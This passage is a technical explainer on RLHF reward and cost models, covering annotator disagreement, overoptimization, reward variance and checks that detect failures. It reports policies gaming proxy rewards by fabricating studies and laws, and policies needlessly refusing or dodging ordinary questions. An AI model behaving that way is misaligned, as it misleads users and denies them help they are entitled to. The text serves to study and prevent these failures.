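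Always following the most concerned annotator is unworkable. Suppose each annotator mistakenly marks a harmless response "unsafe" 2% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 6% with three annotators and 87% with a hundred, so the rule would become stricter with every person hired. It could also deny answers to people with a legitimate need. For example, one of the prompts that most divided PluriHarms raters was a question about which objects the academic literature documents in cases of self-harm, which a nurse or a worried parent might have good reason to know. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

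A limit on the share of objectors lies between the two. If no more than 10% of annotators may consider a response unsafe, its cost must not exceed ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. For 5%, the limit is −2.94. The developer has to apply this limit to each response, not to the average. This approach also requires clean labels, because random errors alone can push the share of "unsafe" labels above 10%.

The share of annotators who must object before a response is held back should depend on who would be hurt and how badly. For rudeness or dark humour, the average annotator is a reasonable guide, and users can adjust the setting for themselves. For injuries, especially to people who never chose to use the system, a 10% objection should be enough to hold back a response until someone has found out the reason. The objectors may be the only ones who noticed the wrong dose, in which case it doesn't matter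 how few they are. They may belong to the group that would be harmed, as with the students who needed the grant. If they only dislike the subject, the response can go through.

Researchers can find out why annotators disagreed only if the dataset keeps each person's answer, along with a severity grade and a one-sentence explanation. Merging the answers into a single label discards most of this information, and no later choice of limit can recover it.

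## Testing the learned reward and cost before and during training

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are annotator judgements that were not used to fit the model. This accuracy measures how well the model ranks responses like those in the dataset. But training the policy moves it towards responses that no annotator has judged, especially ones the reward model overrates.

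Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one response in 1,000 and is right about the rest. A test with 1,000 comparisons contains about two of these overrated responses, so they lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But if the system writes 1,000 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, the chance that the user gets an overrated response is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With ten responses per prompt, the chance is about 1%.

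### When the score rises and quality falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a score for some irrelevant feature. If that score is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others (invented values), the learned rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses sampled from the starting model. The table shows the best policy for several strengths of the KL penalty.

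| KL penalty β | Share of the third response | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from the second response to the first, which is a real improvement. With a weaker penalty it shifts to the third, and the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses falls to almost zero. The learned score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

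Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers fitted smaller proxy models to 90% of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

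best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d).

The constant a describes the early gain and b how quickly it erodes. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies of any size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

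Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was fitted to. Random noise alone would not explain it. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, both normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy score. The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

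Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the paper's theory limits the gain to at most σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2M)), where σ is the spread of true quality. This limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by 37%.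 The theory also implies that doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

True quality doesn't always fall as the proxy score rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (October 2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score had no matching rise in the gold score. But the gold score levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

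Both proxies had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%, but policies trained against them failed in opposite ways. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of tests, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Other recent experiments did find a decline. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains on scores from a written checklist, the gold score on a separate set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training score climbed to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The estimated KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence does not prove that the policy is still sound.

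### Reusing a finished reward model

A reward model that has trained one policy well may fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze finished reward models for Half-Cheetah and used them to train new policies from scratch. They varied how much the original policy trained while the reward model was learning, but kept the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original policies better but the new ones worse. They tested ten reward models per setting and trained five new policies with each.

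When the policy that produced the clips had practiced the most, nearly all the compared clips showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that these reward models were trained on too little data from the stage between stumbling and running, which every new policy has to pass through. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 had the opposite cause, since those labels covered only beginners' play.

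A second test used a small grid with two rooms, where policies earned true reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and a single reward network sometimes gave squares there a high reward by accident. Some new policies headed for those squares and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new policy did at least as well as the original.

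Ensembles don't reliably fix the problem, though. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two proxies' scores as the reward, the trained policy's win rate against its starting model was 61.4%, versus 66.6% with one proxy. McKinney and colleagues also used simple tasks and simulated labels, so their results don't show how often reuse fails in language models. Developers who want to reuse a reward model should still train a trial policy with it first, particularly if the starting model has changed.

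### Accurate but flat

A policy can also learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Suppose a policy writes response A half the time and response B the other half. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank A higher, but the policy gradient towards A is proportional to the difference between the scores, so it is 100 times smaller with the second model.

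Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the rewards among responses the policy is likely to write shrinks. A reward model that uses most of its range on responses the policy never writes will give similar rewards to the ones it is likely to write.

The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained with several reward models, all put on a common scale. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward. The table shows four of the seven reward functions.

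| Reward function | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, deliberately flattened | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first few epochs (passes through the training prompts), some learned rewards worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, though six models is a small sample.

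The variance of the learned reward mostly affects training speed. Razin and colleagues note that during longer training with a learned reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy. Low variance does no harm in best-of-n sampling, because only the ranking counts.

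### Mistakes in two models

With a cost model as well, there are more mistakes for training to exploit.

| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The policy learns an overrated response | The policy gives up a useful response |
| Cost | The policy gives up a harmless response, often by refusing | The policy learns a harmful response |

Suppose the reward model and the cost model each make an exploitable mistake on one in 1,000 responses, and never on the same response. The chance of finding at least one mistake among 1,000 samples is then 86%, compared with 63% for one model alone. During training, the multiplier λ also magnifies errors in the cost. At λ = 4, underrating a response's cost by 1 raises its combined score as much as overrating its reward by 4. Harmful responses often deserve a high reward, because a detailed crime plan does give the user what they asked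 for, so a mistake in the cost alone can be enough to make training favor them.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in the reward does no harm in best-of-n sampling. A constant error in the cost, however, effectively shifts the limit. If the limit is 0 and every learned cost is too low by 1, a policy with a measured average cost of 0 exceeds the limit by 1.

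Overestimated costs are harder to find than underestimated ones. Training makes harmful responses with underestimated costs more common, so people see them when they sample the policy's output. Harmless responses with overestimated costs are replaced by refusals, which look safe. Finding these overestimates requires prompts that somebody has already decided the policy should answer.

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. A harmless prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. The two groups need separate scores because a policy that refuses everything handles 44% of all prompts correctly and one that never refuses handles 56%.

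Pandit and colleagues had people judge two policies' responses to XSTest prompts. The Safe RLHF policy responded properly to 221 harmless prompts and 179 harmful ones, and the policy from their own method responded properly to 225 and 191. Both policies failed on roughly a tenth of the harmless prompts, and the difference between them there is well within chance. The difference on harmful prompts is more convincing.

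If the Safe RLHF cost model had been as strict during training as it was in the same researchers' tests, the policy should have refused far more often. This suggests that the model's misplaced zero came from how they ran it in those tests.

XSTest mainly detects refusals triggered by alarming words. It would probably miss the policies in Wang and colleagues' experiment that stopped answering ordinary factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. A reward model caused this behavior, since the experiment had no cost model.

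### Checks before training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A developer could run such tests in the following order, with the first three before training.

| Check | Sign of failure | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy by category | One category far below the others | Mistakes on kinds of response outside the test data |
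| Deliberately altered pairs | The score changes with length or a keyword, or stays the same when a fact becomes wrong | Features nobody thought to alter |
| Fresh safety labels near a cost of zero | Far more or fewer than half of the labels are "unsafe" | Wrong costs far from zero; harm that annotators overlook |
| Human comparisons during training | The learned reward rises, but people don't prefer the newer policy | Faults people can't see; rare harms |
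| Fixed audit set | More harmful answers or needless refusals than before | Problems with prompts unlike those in the set |
| Stopping rule | A measure crosses a limit set in advance | Anything the other checks miss |

**Accuracy.** An overall accuracy of 85% can hide an accuracy of 55% on a category that makes up only a twentieth of the data. The test should include responses from the policy about to be trained, because Razin and colleagues' second reward model looked accurate only on other models' responses. Those responses also show whether the reward model scores them all about the same. Even a clearly more accurate reward model may not lead to a better policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that reward models that reason in writing before scoring did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but that their advantage shrank and often reversed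 once a policy was trained on their scores.

**Altered pairs.** A program changes one feature of a response, leaves the rest alone and scores it again. Wang and colleagues wrote eight rewrites, which removed features such as formatting, disclaimers or closing summaries. For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the gain in proxy score that true quality didn't match. With the Llama proxy, it accounted for at most 4%. The eight rewrites together explained 6% to 30% of this gain, so most of it came from features they didn't cover.

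The reverse test changes the content and keeps the style, for example by replacing a correct dose with a wrong one. Both proxies would probably have failed it, because they gave about the same reward whether or not a response adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user. The gold score was clearly lower for responses that adopted the wrong answer.

A simple penalty may not fix a known bias. When Wang and colleagues penalised length, responses became shorter, but the win rate against the starting model fell from 66.6% to 60.4%.

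To check the cost's zero point, the developer collects responses with a predicted cost close to zero and has people label them as safe or unsafe. About half should be unsafe. If annotators mark 140 out of 200 as unsafe, the costs are too low by about ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.2. Each category of harm needs its own sample, because costs that are too low for fraud and too high for medicine can cancel out. The developer should repeat this check as the policy changes, much as Li and colleagues do when they adjust their dead zone.

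### Checks during training

At regular intervals, annotators compare responses from the current policy with those from an earlier version, without knowing which is which. If people truly prefer the new version 55% of the time, about 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The check fails if annotators favor the same polish that the reward model does. It will also usually miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

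The developer can also use these comparisons to refit the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same amount of training over k rounds, with a refitted model in each, raises the final gold score by b × d × ln k. By this estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey also reports diminishing gains from repeated refitting.

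Feedback can also enter training directly as random audits. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of responses and deducted a penalty if the proxy had overrated a response by too much. They kept the expected penalty the same, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Auditing 2% of responses gave a win rate of 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without audits, while auditing 20% gave 71.4%. One likely reason is that rare, very large penalties make training erratic. But the run produced about 307,000 responses, so auditing 20% takes about 61,000 gold scores. A model can easily provide that many, but getting them from people would be expensive.

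The **audit set** is a fixed collection of prompts that no one uses to fit the models or adjust the training settings. It should include ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful, and people should judge the responses. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the results reflects a change in the policy or in the judging.

The set becomes less useful for measuring safety if the developer uses it to choose among versions. Suppose 20 versions are all truly safe on 80% of prompts. With 500 prompts and independent random errors, the highest-scoring version will appear about three percentage points safer than it is. The final version therefore needs a test on new prompts.

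The developer should write down before training what will end it, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue. For example, training could stop when two human checks in a row show no improvement, or when harmful answers or needless refusals exceed a set share of the audit set. The developer then returns to the last version that passed. Limits on harmful answers should apply to the share of unsafe responses, because the average cost can be low even when some responses are unsafe.

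Checks during training need to catch a plateau in quality as well as a decline. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score stopped improving at step 370 and stayed level until step 600, while the proxy score kept rising. A rule that waited for a decline would never have stopped that run, although nearly all of the later rise in the proxy score reflected no real improvement.

Small checks can also stop a good run too early. If people prefer each new version 55% of the time, a check with 100 comparisons will show no improvement about one time in six, compared with about one in 40 for a check with 400. Requiring two failures in a row makes false alarms rarer, but it lets a policy that is getting worse train for longer.
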